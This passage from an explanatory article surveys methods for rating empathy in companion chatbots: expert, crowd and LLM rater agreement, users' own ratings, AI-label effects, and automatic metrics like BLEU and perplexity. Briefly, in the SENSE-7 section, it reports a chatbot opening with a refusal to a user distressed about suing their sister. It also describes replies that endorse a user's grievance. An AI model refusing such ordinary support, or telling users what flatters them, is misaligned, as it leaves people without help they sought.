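| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The preprint reports the crowd's median as 0.20 in its discussion but 0.33 in its results section. The median of the 21 values in its table is also 0.33.

The experts agreed most about features they could point to in the text, such as whether a reply contained a follow-up question or advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such questions make raters guess at the supporter's intentions and the other person's state of mind. The conversations may also have affected agreement, since each question set was applied to different ones. A typical exchange was 72 words long in the EPITOME set and 226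 in the Perceived Empathy set, which gave raters more text to judge from.

In companion chatbots, the qualities that are easiest to rate reliably are those closest to sociability, such as asking questions. Understanding is central to perceived empathy but harder to rate reliably. A developer who keeps only the reliable rating items will therefore measure something narrower than she intended.

Asking more questions about understanding doesn't necessarily help. On the six near-synonymous Perceived Empathy questions, from "understood" to "seen", agreement among experts ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, while crowdworkers' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. The answers overlap so much that these six of the 21 results provide little more information than one result would.

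### Reading the language model's result

The LLM's median agreement of 0.60, against 0.58 for the experts, does not show that it is a better judge than an expert, because the two were measured differently. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but compared the LLM with the median of all three, which reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks. This difference probably explains why the LLM reached 0.59 on interpretations when the experts reached only 0.29 with one another. Chi and colleagues, who found similar agreement between two newer models and clinically trained raters, give the same warning about their own figures.

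The LLM also had much better instructions than most of the crowd. Its prompt contained seven worked examples of weak replies with better alternatives, advice such as validating feelings before offering solutions, and three conversations that the experts had already scored. The close match therefore shows that a language model can apply these experts' approach when given a good description of it. It is weaker evidence that the model's ratings would match other people's understanding of empathy.

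Its worst result was on dismissive replies, where its agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.17. GPT-4o and Claude did no better. Dismissive replies may be rare, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 with one another on the same conversations. A developer who used one of these models to screen a companion's replies could miss the ones most likely to hurt a lonely user.

### Why crowdworkers gave higher marks

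Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. On EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong interpretation in 50% of conversations, while experts found it in 20%. Kumar and colleagues think crowdworkers apply a rule like "it's the thought that counts" and reward the supporter's apparent good intentions, while experts judge the words used. They also say the crowdworkers may have put in less effort.

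One EPITOME reply was "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this a weak exploration because it was superficial and sent the person elsewhere for help, but a crowdworker gave it the top mark. The same crowdworker counted "I reconnected with an old friend" as showing understanding, though it describes only the supporter's own life.

Generosity alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose experts give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and crowdworkers give them 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both groups rank the replies identically. With squared gaps, weighted kappa is 1 minus the average squared gap divided by the average expected by chance. Every gap here is two points, so the observed average is 4. Pairing each expert mark with every crowd mark gives a chance average of 6.5:

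kappa = 1 − 4 / 6.5 ≈ 0.38

That kind of disagreement may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, because it wouldn't change the ranking. But Kumar and colleagues also found that crowdworkers interpreted replies in opposite ways. The experts found the reply "we all wish things were different" dismissive, but only one of the four crowdworkers who explained their marks for it agreed. Another thought it validated the other person's emotions, a third that it encouraged them to say more, and the fourth that it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts marked as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

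Matthew Groh, a co-author, compares empathic communication to a muscle in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, saying that people who haven't trained it won't reliably recognise it in a conversation. That may be too pessimistic, since Kumar and colleagues report in their 2026 study of practice with language models that ordinary participants reliably judged replies that met expert criteria to be more empathic. Lay people may see a clear difference between two replies but still be poor at scoring either one.

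An hour of training for crowdworkers seems worth the money. EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback. In Kumar and colleagues' table, their agreement with the experts averages 0.53 across EPITOME's three questions, about as good as the experts' agreement with one another. For the other three question sets, the crowd's agreement with the experts averages between 0.23 and 0.35. EPITOME's short exchanges and three-point scale may account for some of the difference. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training does not close the gap between crowdworkers and experts, because EPITOME's crowdworkers still fell short of the experts on explorations.

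### What the support-seekers thought

In the Perceived Empathy collection, the people who had described their troubles also used six of the nine questions to rate the replies they received. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with theirs more than experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11. If the goal is to measure perceived empathy, the untrained crowdworkers did so better than the experts.

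Kumar and colleagues suspect that the match between the crowdworkers' and support-seekers' marks overstates how much the two groups agree. The support-seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to give a low mark to a stranger who has tried to help. If crowdworkers feel the same pressure, the marks will be similar even if the two groups noticed different things.

Shared generosity can't be the full explanation. When kappa is weighted by squared gaps, two unrelated sets of marks get a kappa of about 0, however generous both groups are, so the crowdworkers must have picked up something of what the recipients felt. Shared generosity could still explain why the experts did worse, because strict marks lower kappa even when the ranking is right. If the experts ranked the replies as well as the crowdworkers did and spread their marks as widely, they would have had to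 mark about two standard deviations below the recipients for kappa to fall from 0.33 to 0.11. That gap is large but possible, because recipients rarely gave marks below 5.

The rival explanation is that experts measure technique. They can tell whether a supporter asked an open question or paraphrased well, but a reply's technique may not reflect how much it comforts the person receiving it. Research on therapy gives this some support. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of their therapist's empathy predicted the success of therapy better than ratings by observers or therapists.

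High ratings can also be informative. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients rated their oncologists' empathy at 85 on average, with many ratings close to the maximum of 100, while the oncologists rated their own at 62. The two sets barely correlated (0.12). The patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional wellbeing after the consultation, but the oncologists' ratings were not. However, the oncologists were rating themselves, which is different from rating a stranger's transcript. The patients also reported both the empathy and their own satisfaction, so a good mood might have raised both ratings.

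I would give more weight to the rival explanation for a companion chatbot, whose purpose is to make a particular person feel understood. 

Expert ratings still show whether a reply follows good practice, which matters when the user is a poor judge of what is good for them.

### What lay readers miss

After his daughter forgets her Sunday call, a retired man might tell his chatbot that she has stopped caring about him. The chatbot could answer, "That hurts. After all you've done for her, she clearly takes you for granted." The reply is warm, and he may well like it, but it agrees with a guess about his daughter that could be wrong.

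Chi and colleagues call this endorsement and rate it separately from comfort and from reframing, which means offering another way to see the situation. They collected three replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, one for each role, to each of 30 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Ninety-four American adults rated the replies, about three adults per reply, and two clinically trained raters independently scored 60 of the 90 replies.

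The clinically trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%), even though the questionnaire asked about endorsement directly. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters also found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. In the full set of almost 9,000 replies, which language models scored, the friend role produced more endorsement than the therapist role.

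Single lay raters had a reliability of 0.08 on endorsement and 0.29 on comfort. By the averaging formula, reaching 0.6 would take 18 raters for endorsement and four for comfort. A typical study, with three raters per reply, therefore provides some information about warmth but very little about whether the chatbot is reinforcing a grievance.

The clinically trained raters also found endorsement difficult to rate; their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.80 on comfort. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since someone who has been treated badly may need to hear it. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off.

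### When experts disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together, and they did not know which model wrote each reply. Because they share a field and two of them have worked together, they may agree more than experts in general. Their reliability was still poor on all eight qualities they rated. For empathy and validation it was 0.20, where 1 would mean that all the variation in the ratings came from real differences between replies.

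Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists prioritised different things. One looked first for anything harmful and was fairly satisfied if they found nothing. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third put cultural context first and marked most strictly. On a five-point scale for empathy, the most generous and the strictest psychiatrist differed by an average of 1.24 points.

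The psychiatrists differed most over whether replies were clear enough about the limits of AI. The strictest gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The most generous was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the generous one gave a reply a 4, the strict one gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Those marks average to 3, which neither would have given. By the averaging formula, using three psychiatrists instead of one raises the reliability for empathy from 0.20 to 0.43, but the average blends three philosophies. Jafari and colleagues argue that researchers should keep such disagreements in the data, which is surely right when the disagreement is this consistent.

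Many of these messages concerned suicide, self-harm or psychosis, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about those. Raters might agree more about ordinary companionship chats, where the stakes are far lower.

Training raters on one detailed scheme can also help them agree. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), psychology students learned a common scheme and then rated four parts of empathy, with reliabilities of 0.60 or more. They were not clinicians and had no long-held philosophy to defend. Their agreement shows that the scheme can be taught, but not whether it describes what a client finds empathetic.

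### Whether the choice of raters changes the winner

Raters who disagree about individual conversations may still agree about which chatbot is better. Finch and colleagues tested this with 400 conversations, each 30 turns long, between students and four chatbots from 2020 and 2021. They compared the ratings of the 46 students who held the conversations to those of three outside groups: eight other students, 32 experienced crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. Everyone used the same instructions and rated the same eight qualities, including emotional understanding, relevance and consistency.

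The groups agreed little on individual conversations. For emotional understanding, the crowdworkers and the students who had chatted with the bots reached only 0.24 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Finch and colleagues then compared the gaps each group found between chatbots. For each pair of chatbots, they calculated an effect size, which for Likert scores is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They then averaged the absolute difference between two groups' effect sizes over all the pairs. If crowdworkers put one chatbot 0.3 ahead of another and students put it 0.4 ahead, the groups differ by 0.1 on that pair.

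When the developers were excluded, the groups' Likert results rarely differed by more than 0.2. Replacing students with crowdworkers would therefore have changed most comparisons only slightly, since much of the disagreement about single conversations averaged out. The developers saw larger gaps between chatbots than the other groups did, probably because they gave more extreme marks. A developer who tests a companion chatbot on colleagues may thus find an improvement that ordinary users would barely notice.

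Finch and colleagues recommend Likert ratings because pairwise choices varied more from group to group. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most groups made about half as many pairwise choices as Likert ratings, and fewer judgements make for noisier results. Finch and colleagues also had to use a different kind of effect size for the choices. The findings about the three developers and eight outside students are tentative too, because those groups are so small.

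Other evidence suggests that lay people and professionals can prefer the same replies. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both groups generally preferred language models' replies to those of human therapists, though only 23 therapists took part. Raters agree most easily when one option is clearly better. The four chatbots in Finch and colleagues' study were far cruder than current ones, and two polished companions might differ only in something subtle, such as how readily they take the user's side in a quarrel.

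Finch and colleagues found one advantage in using raters who had not taken part in the conversation. When judging whether a chatbot contradicted itself, the two groups of outside lay raters came closest to each other, perhaps because they had no feelings about the chat to bias them. For emotional understanding, however, a participant's feelings about the chat are part of what the researcher wants to know.

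## Ratings by the people who held the conversation

Users know things that the transcript doesn't show, such as what they meant and what they hoped to hear. One participant in SENSE-7, the study for which Suh and colleagues designed their seven-dimension instrument, typed "simple steps to adopt". The chatbot took this to be about adopting a child, but the participant wanted to adopt a leadership style that was both kind and firm. An outside rater might have found the reply helpful and considerate, and only the user could report that the chatbot had misunderstood the request.

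This private knowledge can also make users' ratings unfair. The same participant marked a reply down for not including videos, though they had never asked for any. The low mark reflected real disappointment, but no chatbot could have predicted the reason for it.

### Rating every reply

Suh and colleagues emailed a random sample of employees at a large technology company. Over about four weeks, 109 of them completed an exit survey and at least five conversations each, for a total of 695. Participants talked to the chatbot about their own tasks and problems. Information tasks such as writing made up 44% of the conversations, personal issues 30% and problems at work 26%. These conversations are more natural than those in which crowdworkers play a character, although the participants wanted help rather than company and earned up to $100. Only ten were in the oldest age band, 56 to 65.

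Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four chatbots without saying which. Two ran on GPT-4, one of them with extra instructions to be empathetic. Another ran on Llama 2, and the last ran on GPT-3.5 with an added step that kept track of what the user wanted. These models are now several generations old, so their average scores are weak evidence about current companions, but the way people arrive at a rating has probably changed less.

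Before each conversation, participants read definitions of the seven dimensions, stated how much empathy they wanted and filled in a short mood questionnaire. Afterwards they rated every reply in the transcript, overall and on each dimension, except those where they thought empathy wasn't relevant. They then rated the conversation as a whole. The procedure is laborious, but it lets researchers see where a conversation went wrong.

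### The cost of one poor reply

Suh and colleagues found that users rated the chatbot's overall empathy about 0.66 points lower in conversations where they had marked at least one reply as poor or very poor on some dimension. This estimate controls for the chatbot, the topic and the participant's characteristics. By comparison, GPT-4 with extra instructions to be empathetic scored only 0.35 points higher than the plain version.

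A poor reply seems to lower the overall rating by more than averaging would predict. Participants rated the empathy of about 4.6 replies per conversation, so if the overall rating were the average of those marks, a single 2 in place of a 4 would lower it by about 0.43. The rest of the drop may come from a bad reply making users think less of the good ones, though some conversations contained several poor replies.

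The direction of cause is also uncertain. Participants marked the replies only after the conversation had ended, so those who disliked the conversation may have been more likely to find fault with particular replies. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns against 9.5 for those without one, and a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to give a poor reply. To test whether poor replies lower the overall rating, researchers would have to insert them at random and measure the effect.

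Some of the poor replies were too cautious. One participant wrote about their guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister. The chatbot said it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and recommended talking to a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The participant accepted the recommendation but objected that the reply opened with a refusal, calling it "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". An expert who looked first for harm might have found that reply acceptable.

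### Seven marks that move together

The seven ratings that users gave after each conversation had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between them. Alpha was higher for individual replies, at 0.96. Suh and colleagues conclude that the seven dimensions may reflect one underlying quality.

The seven scores may rise and fall together because chatbots that are good at one dimension are good at the others, or because users form a single impression and rate everything in line with it. Users rated empathy higher when they had completed their task (correlation 0.62) and when the interaction felt positive (0.66), which suggests that general satisfaction plays a large part in their ratings. In either case, researchers can't treat the scores as separate findings.

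Some differences between dimensions remained. Response appropriateness averaged 4.13, while relational continuity, which covers memory, averaged only 3.83. Among the 2,324 replies for which users considered all seven dimensions relevant, 195 (8.4%) got a poor mark on one dimension and a good mark on another. Those replies are the most useful to a developer because they show what specifically needs fixing. Users' comments help in the same way. One participant had told the chatbot about sometimes cutting the dog's walks short, and said that when the chatbot mentioned this later, it "made me feel heard".

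### Mood, expectations and politeness

The mood users brought to the conversation had little effect on their empathy ratings in SENSE-7. Suh and colleagues measured positive and negative mood on scales from 5 to 25. A positive-mood score ten points higher went with an empathy rating 0.15 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Negative mood made almost no difference. The participants were mostly working people on ordinary days, so the result may not hold for someone who is grieving.

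Attitudes to AI mattered more. Ratings were 0.20 higher for each extra point of trust in AI, on a five-point scale, and 0.24 lower for each extra point of interest in using AI daily. Keen users may expect more, though Suh and colleagues did not test this. How much empathy people said beforehand that they wanted had no clear effect.

Ratings also depended a good deal on who gave them. All the variables Suh and colleagues measured together accounted for 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Allowing for stable differences between participants raised this to 50%. Roughly a fifth of the variation therefore came from differences between people that the questionnaires had not captured, such as how generously they rated. When each chatbot in a study has only a handful of users, researchers could easily mistake a generous group for a better chatbot.

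People can rate AI's empathy even when they haven't just used it. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, participants completed the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale after five days of friendly conversation with AI and after a comparison period of journaling. They gave AI 67.8 out of 100 after conversation and 51.6 after journaling. The journaling score must largely reflect what they already thought of AI, and that opinion presumably influenced the 67.8 too.

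Users may also be too polite to give a chatbot a low rating, like the support-seekers who hesitated to give a stranger a low mark. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, interviewed people who had used an exercise-coaching chatbot for six weeks. One had at first avoided giving it negative feedback, "because I was afraid that the bot would be mad at me". Researchers can reduce this fear by collecting ratings outside the chat and telling users that the chatbot will not see them.

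Finally, a long study can end with high ratings because people who disliked the chatbot stopped using it and so stopped rating it. In SENSE-7, 151 people submitted at least one conversation, but the analysis covers only the 109 who finished.

### Predicting users' ratings from the transcript

Suh and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict what users had felt. After excluding 23 conversations that were too sensitive to anonymise, they gave GPT-4o the text of the other 672 and the definitions of the seven dimensions. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 to 5. They used the rounded average of the user's marks for individual replies as the correct answer.

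Users were generous in their ratings. By this measure, 314 conversations were very good, 290 good, 48 neutral, 15 poor and 5 very poor. GPT-4o matched the user's rating in 48.7% of cases. Random guessing among the five options would be right in 20%, and a program that always answered "very good" would be right in 314 of 672 cases, or 46.7%. GPT-4o matched about 13 more conversations than that program would.

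| Method | Exact match | Within one point | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 96.0% | 0.369 |
| Always "very good" | 46.7% | 89.9% | None |
| Always "good" | 43.2% | 97.0% | None |

Suh and colleagues acknowledge the 47% baseline for exact matches. They describe the within-one-point results as strong, but always answering "good" would have scored slightly higher on that measure.

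The rank correlation is better evidence that GPT-4o detected something, because a program that always gives the same answer can't put conversations in order. The correlation is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. GPT-4o's was 0.369, which means it tended to place the conversations that users liked above those they didn't, but with many mistakes. That is not accurate enough to judge a single conversation, but it might be enough to compare two chatbots over hundreds of conversations, provided the mistakes didn't favour one of them.

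Accuracy is also a weak measure of whether a classifier can identify bad conversations. Only 20 were rated poor or very poor, so a classifier could miss all of them and lose only three percentage points of accuracy.

Some of GPT-4o's errors were probably unavoidable, since the unspoken wish for videos wasn't in the transcript. Suh and colleagues don't report how well human readers would have done, so 0.369 may reflect the limits of the text as much as a weakness of the model.

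### Knowing that the partner is a machine

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing that a partner is an AI by showing people the same words under different labels. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students aged 18 to 35 exchange answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance by people or by a language model, and either kind could be labelled as human or AI. Students then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness. Closeness averaged 4.17 when they believed the partner was human and 3.72 when they believed it was an AI.

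That gap is about a quarter of the typical spread in the students' answers. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect. Readers rated advice labelled as written by an AI as less empathic than advice labelled as written by a human, by 0.27 of the typical spread. The difference was almost as large (0.26) for advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together.

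*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports that, in nine studies by Rubin and colleagues with 6,282 participants, people found identical AI replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. According to a Harvard account of the research, this difference almost disappeared for replies that focused on understanding the person's point of view, but remained for replies about sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. People seem to find it easier to believe that a machine understands them than that it cares about them.

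People who know they are talking to a bot also react differently to its expressions of empathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user called the chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying. Another could tell it was a bot but felt that it was "trying to be understanding".

Knowing that the partner is an AI can change the conversation as well as the rating. In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, students wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. The partner's replies were written in advance, so they couldn't change in response. In a live chat, a user who writes less gives the chatbot less to respond to, so the conversation itself may become worse.

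This penalty is more than bias, because people who use a companion normally know it is a chatbot, and their doubts about whether it cares are part of how they experience it. Ratings collected under a false human label will therefore probably be too high. Hiding the source still makes sense for a researcher who wants to compare the quality of the words.

### Two studies that seem to conflict

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, analysed 96 text conversations between a crowdworker and a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 59 between two crowdworkers. Participants read a news article and wrote about it before discussing it with their partner. They rated human partners 5.42 out of 7 for "genuine empathy" and chatbots 4.04, but they rated the quality of the conversation higher with chatbots.

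Liu and colleagues collected quality ratings only in the 2024 part of their data, which contains 102 of the conversations. Chatbots led there by more than one point on a five-point scale, but this figure is not a simple difference between averages, because it comes from statistical models that adjusted for how empathetic or close the partner seemed. The lead shrank as general empathy ratings rose. A plausible explanation is that users expect less empathy from a chatbot and mind less when it is missing, whereas a cold human partner spoils the conversation.

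Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found a different pattern, which they called the "AI empathy choice paradox". In three of their four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and received a genuine reply from that source. In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them.

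Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the study, but they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said the AI replies made them feel more heard. In the last study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their situations.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wenger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Live chat about a news article | One written reply to a personal situation |
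| Human side | Another crowdworker | Students, online workers or crisis responders, depending on the study |
| Who picked the source | The researchers | The participant |
| Question about empathy | Did the partner have "genuine empathy"? | Was the response empathetic? |
| Higher empathy rating | Human, by 1.38 points out of 7 | AI, by about 0.2 to 0.9 points out of 7 |

Knowing that the partner was a machine can't by itself explain the conflict, because participants in both studies had this information. Wenger and colleagues labelled every source truthfully. Liu and colleagues didn't announce the chatbot, but "Bot:" appeared before its messages. They had no comparison group without this label, so they could not measure its effect.

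The wording of the questions is a more likely cause. A person can find a reply empathetic while believing that the software behind it has no "genuine empathy". Wenger and colleagues' other questions support this explanation, since AI did not reliably beat high-quality human replies on authenticity or on how connected participants felt to the responder. Liu and colleagues' more detailed questions also support it. The gap between humans and chatbots was smallest on seeing the user's point of view (2.66 against 2.33, on a scale from 0 to 4) and largest on sharing the user's emotions (2.37 against 1.62). This matches what Rubin and colleagues found about labels.

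The people the AI was compared with also differed. Wenger and colleagues' AI scored more than 0.8 points higher than student research assistants, but only about 0.2 points higher than crisis responders and writers selected for their empathy. Liu and colleagues' human partners had just read the same article as the participant, which gave them something to share. Liu and colleagues instructed their chatbots to be highly empathetic but to write no more than two sentences at a time, which may have made them seem curt. GPT-4o also rated the chatbots as less empathetic, without being told which partners were human. However, its ratings barely correlated with the users' (0.07), so this is only weak evidence that what the chatbots wrote caused their lower ratings.

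Participants' freedom to choose the AI may also have affected the ratings. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated only the replies they had asked for, and may have picked the AI when they expected it to do well, whereas Liu and colleagues assigned participants a partner.

Much of the other evidence that AI is more empathetic comes from people who took no part in the exchange. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies and found a large advantage for AI, but notes that the studies relied on written text and on ratings by proxies instead of patients. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that outside raters preferred AI replies even when they knew which replies came from AI. Neither result shows how people feel after talking to a chatbot for half an hour.

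The paradox is a reason not to use empathy ratings to predict whether people will want a companion chatbot. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that people may accept clumsier empathy from a friend because the friend knows them. The human writers in these studies were strangers, so they lacked that advantage. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Neither study offered participants a choice between a chatbot and nobody.

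### Instructing a chatbot to show more empathy

Li and colleagues tested whether users prefer a chatbot that expresses more empathy. They compared three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp, all running on GPT-4o. One had instructions not to be empathetic, and a standard version relied on the model's ordinary warmth. The most empathetic version looked for remarks that invited empathy, such as "I could have done better", and answered them as health professionals tend to.

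In a pilot, 21 people each tried one version of the coach in two sessions a few minutes apart. The non-empathetic version generally got higher ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, and the most empathetic version got higher ratings for ease of use. Only four to nine people tried each version, so Li and colleagues rightly treat these results as descriptive.

In the main study, participants switched between three versions of the coach weekly for six weeks, using each version twice. Li and colleagues analysed data from 13 of the 33 people who started, most of them in their twenties. The weekly ratings did not differ statistically significantly between versions. Average enjoyment was 3.86 out of 5 for the non-empathetic coach, 3.64 for the standard one and 3.70 for the most empathetic. Even when asked directly how empathetic the coach had been, participants rated the versions similarly, with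 averages of 4.62, 4.79 and 4.96 respectively. The margins of error on those averages were about 0.8 points either way, so the study could have missed a real difference.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 237 conversations on EPITOME's three parts of empathy. The non-empathetic version of the coach scored significantly lower on all three than the standard and most empathetic versions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Many of the nine people interviewed at the end had not noticed any change. One said they "did not really care about it being empathetic", because the coach was there to get them moving.

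Li and colleagues argue that empathy still worked without being noticed. People's intention to follow the coach's advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the most empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one. Both gains were about 0.011 points per day on a five-point scale, and both were barely statistically significant in a study that tested many outcomes. Average step counts did not differ significantly. Half of the people who dropped out had last talked to the non-empathetic coach, compared with 17% for the most empathetic one, but the difference was only a few people.

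Li and colleagues also conclude that lay people's ratings of empathy may be unreliable. That is fair if the ratings are meant to measure the empathy the chatbot expressed, but a user who noticed no difference has still given a correct answer about perceived empathy.

SENSE-7 reports the opposite result for perceived empathy, with GPT-4 scoring higher when it was instructed to be empathetic. Suh and colleagues based those instructions on the same seven dimensions that participants later rated, and participants read the definitions before every conversation, so they knew what to look for. Li and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had come for help with exercise, and some told the interviewers that they hadn't thought of the coach as having anything to do with empathy.

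People who want company may well value empathy more than people who want to walk further do, but the right amount of empathy can change from day to day. One of Li and colleagues' participants liked the most empathetic coach when life was fairly calm, but found its reflective questions overwhelming when more stressed.

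## Automatic scores from word overlap, classifiers and memory tests

The exercise-coaching study took six weeks to collect usable data from 13 people. A developer who changes a chatbot every day needs results sooner, and a computer can score thousands of replies in minutes at almost no cost. The four best-known automatic scores, BLEU, BERTScore, Distinct-n and perplexity, all predate current chatbots, and none of their formulas includes a measure of empathy.

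### Four formulas

Suppose a user says, "My husband used to make the tea." In the dataset, a person answered, "You must miss him in the mornings," and researchers treat this reference reply as correct. One chatbot says, "You must miss the tea in the mornings." Another says, "Those quiet moments must be hard without him." Most people would find the second chatbot's reply far more understanding.

BLEU counts the n-grams, or sequences of n neighbouring words, that a reply shares with the reference:

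P_n = n-grams in the reply that match the reference / all n-grams in the reply

BLEU-N = b × (P_1 × P_2 × … × P_N)^(1/N)

An n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so the second "the" in the tea reply does not count. The factor b penalises replies shorter than the reference. Both replies here are longer, so b is 1.

| | "You must miss the tea in the mornings" | "Those quiet moments must be hard without him" |
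|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0 |

The worse reply scores higher on BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. On BLEU-4, the most common version, both replies score zero because neither shares four words in a row with the reference. The scores also depend on what the person in the dataset happened to write. If a second person had answered, "It must be hard without him," and matches with either reference counted, the kinder reply would score 0.52 on BLEU-4 and the tea reply would still score zero.

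BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model called BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The program then finds, for each token in the reply, the most similar token in the reference, and averages these similarities to get the precision. Doing the same from the reference to the reply gives the recall. The usual score combines them:

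BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives some credit for paraphrase, so "hard without him" should get some for being close to "miss him". The tea reply would probably still score higher, because it contains six of the reference's seven words.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in all of a chatbot's replies, divided by the total number of n-grams. A chatbot that answers ten users with "I'm sorry to hear that" uses 5 different words out of 50, so its Distinct-1 is 0.10. The score penalises stock phrases, but it is calculated without the reference or any information about the user, so a chatbot could score very well with varied but irrelevant replies.

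Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average prediction error per token:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20. Lower values are better. Researchers usually calculate perplexity on the human reference, so in the tea example neither chatbot's reply would be used. A model can therefore get a low perplexity by giving a high probability to the words "You must miss him in the mornings", even if its own reply is less kind.

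### How the scores compare with human ratings

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate how appropriate replies were, from 1 to 5. Chatbots and people had written the replies to 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum. Of nine automatic scores, BLEU-2 matched the human ratings most closely on Twitter, with a rank correlation of 0.36. No score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on the help forum.

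When the researchers split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.95. Using averages makes people look slightly more consistent than they are, but the gap is still very large. BLEU's average score also fell by about 40% when a reply was more than about six words longer or shorter than the reference, while the human ratings barely changed.

In one published example, someone on Twitter writes that they have never felt sadder and asks whether the other person really wants to hear the story. The reference reply says yes, they have all day, and "youre welcome". A chatbot replied "i'm just so happy for you". People rated this reply poorly, but it scored highly on metrics based on word meanings, which were forerunners of BERTScore. Liu and colleagues suspect that "happy" and "welcome" counted as similar words.

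Perplexity and Distinct-n can also be misleading. In *EmpDG*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a system on the EmpatheticDialogues conversations and compared it with three others. Three professional annotators rated replies to 100 conversations.

| System | Perplexity (lower is better) | Distinct-2 (%) | Emotion accuracy | Human empathy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmpDG | 34.18 | 6.94 | 34% | 3.58 |
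| MoEL | 33.58 | 4.66 | 32% | 3.47 |
| EmoPrepend-1 | 33.35 | 4.29 | 33% | 3.29 |
| Transformer | 33.91 | 4.70 | Not applicable | 3.15 |

The system with the worst perplexity got the best empathy rating, and the one with the lowest empathy rating came second on Distinct-2. Four systems with nearly equal perplexities are weak evidence, but a further test suggests why better perplexity might not go with higher empathy ratings. When the developers removed the component that pushed EmpDG's replies to resemble human ones, perplexity improved to 32.66 but Distinct-2 fell to 3.89, which means the replies became more predictable and more repetitive.

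### Why researchers still use them

Lee and colleagues reviewed work on emotional-support systems from 2020 to May 2024 and found no standard way of evaluating them. Their list of metrics cites 18 studies for BLEU, 14 each for perplexity and Distinct-n, and two for BERTScore. It cites only eight for human ratings of empathy.

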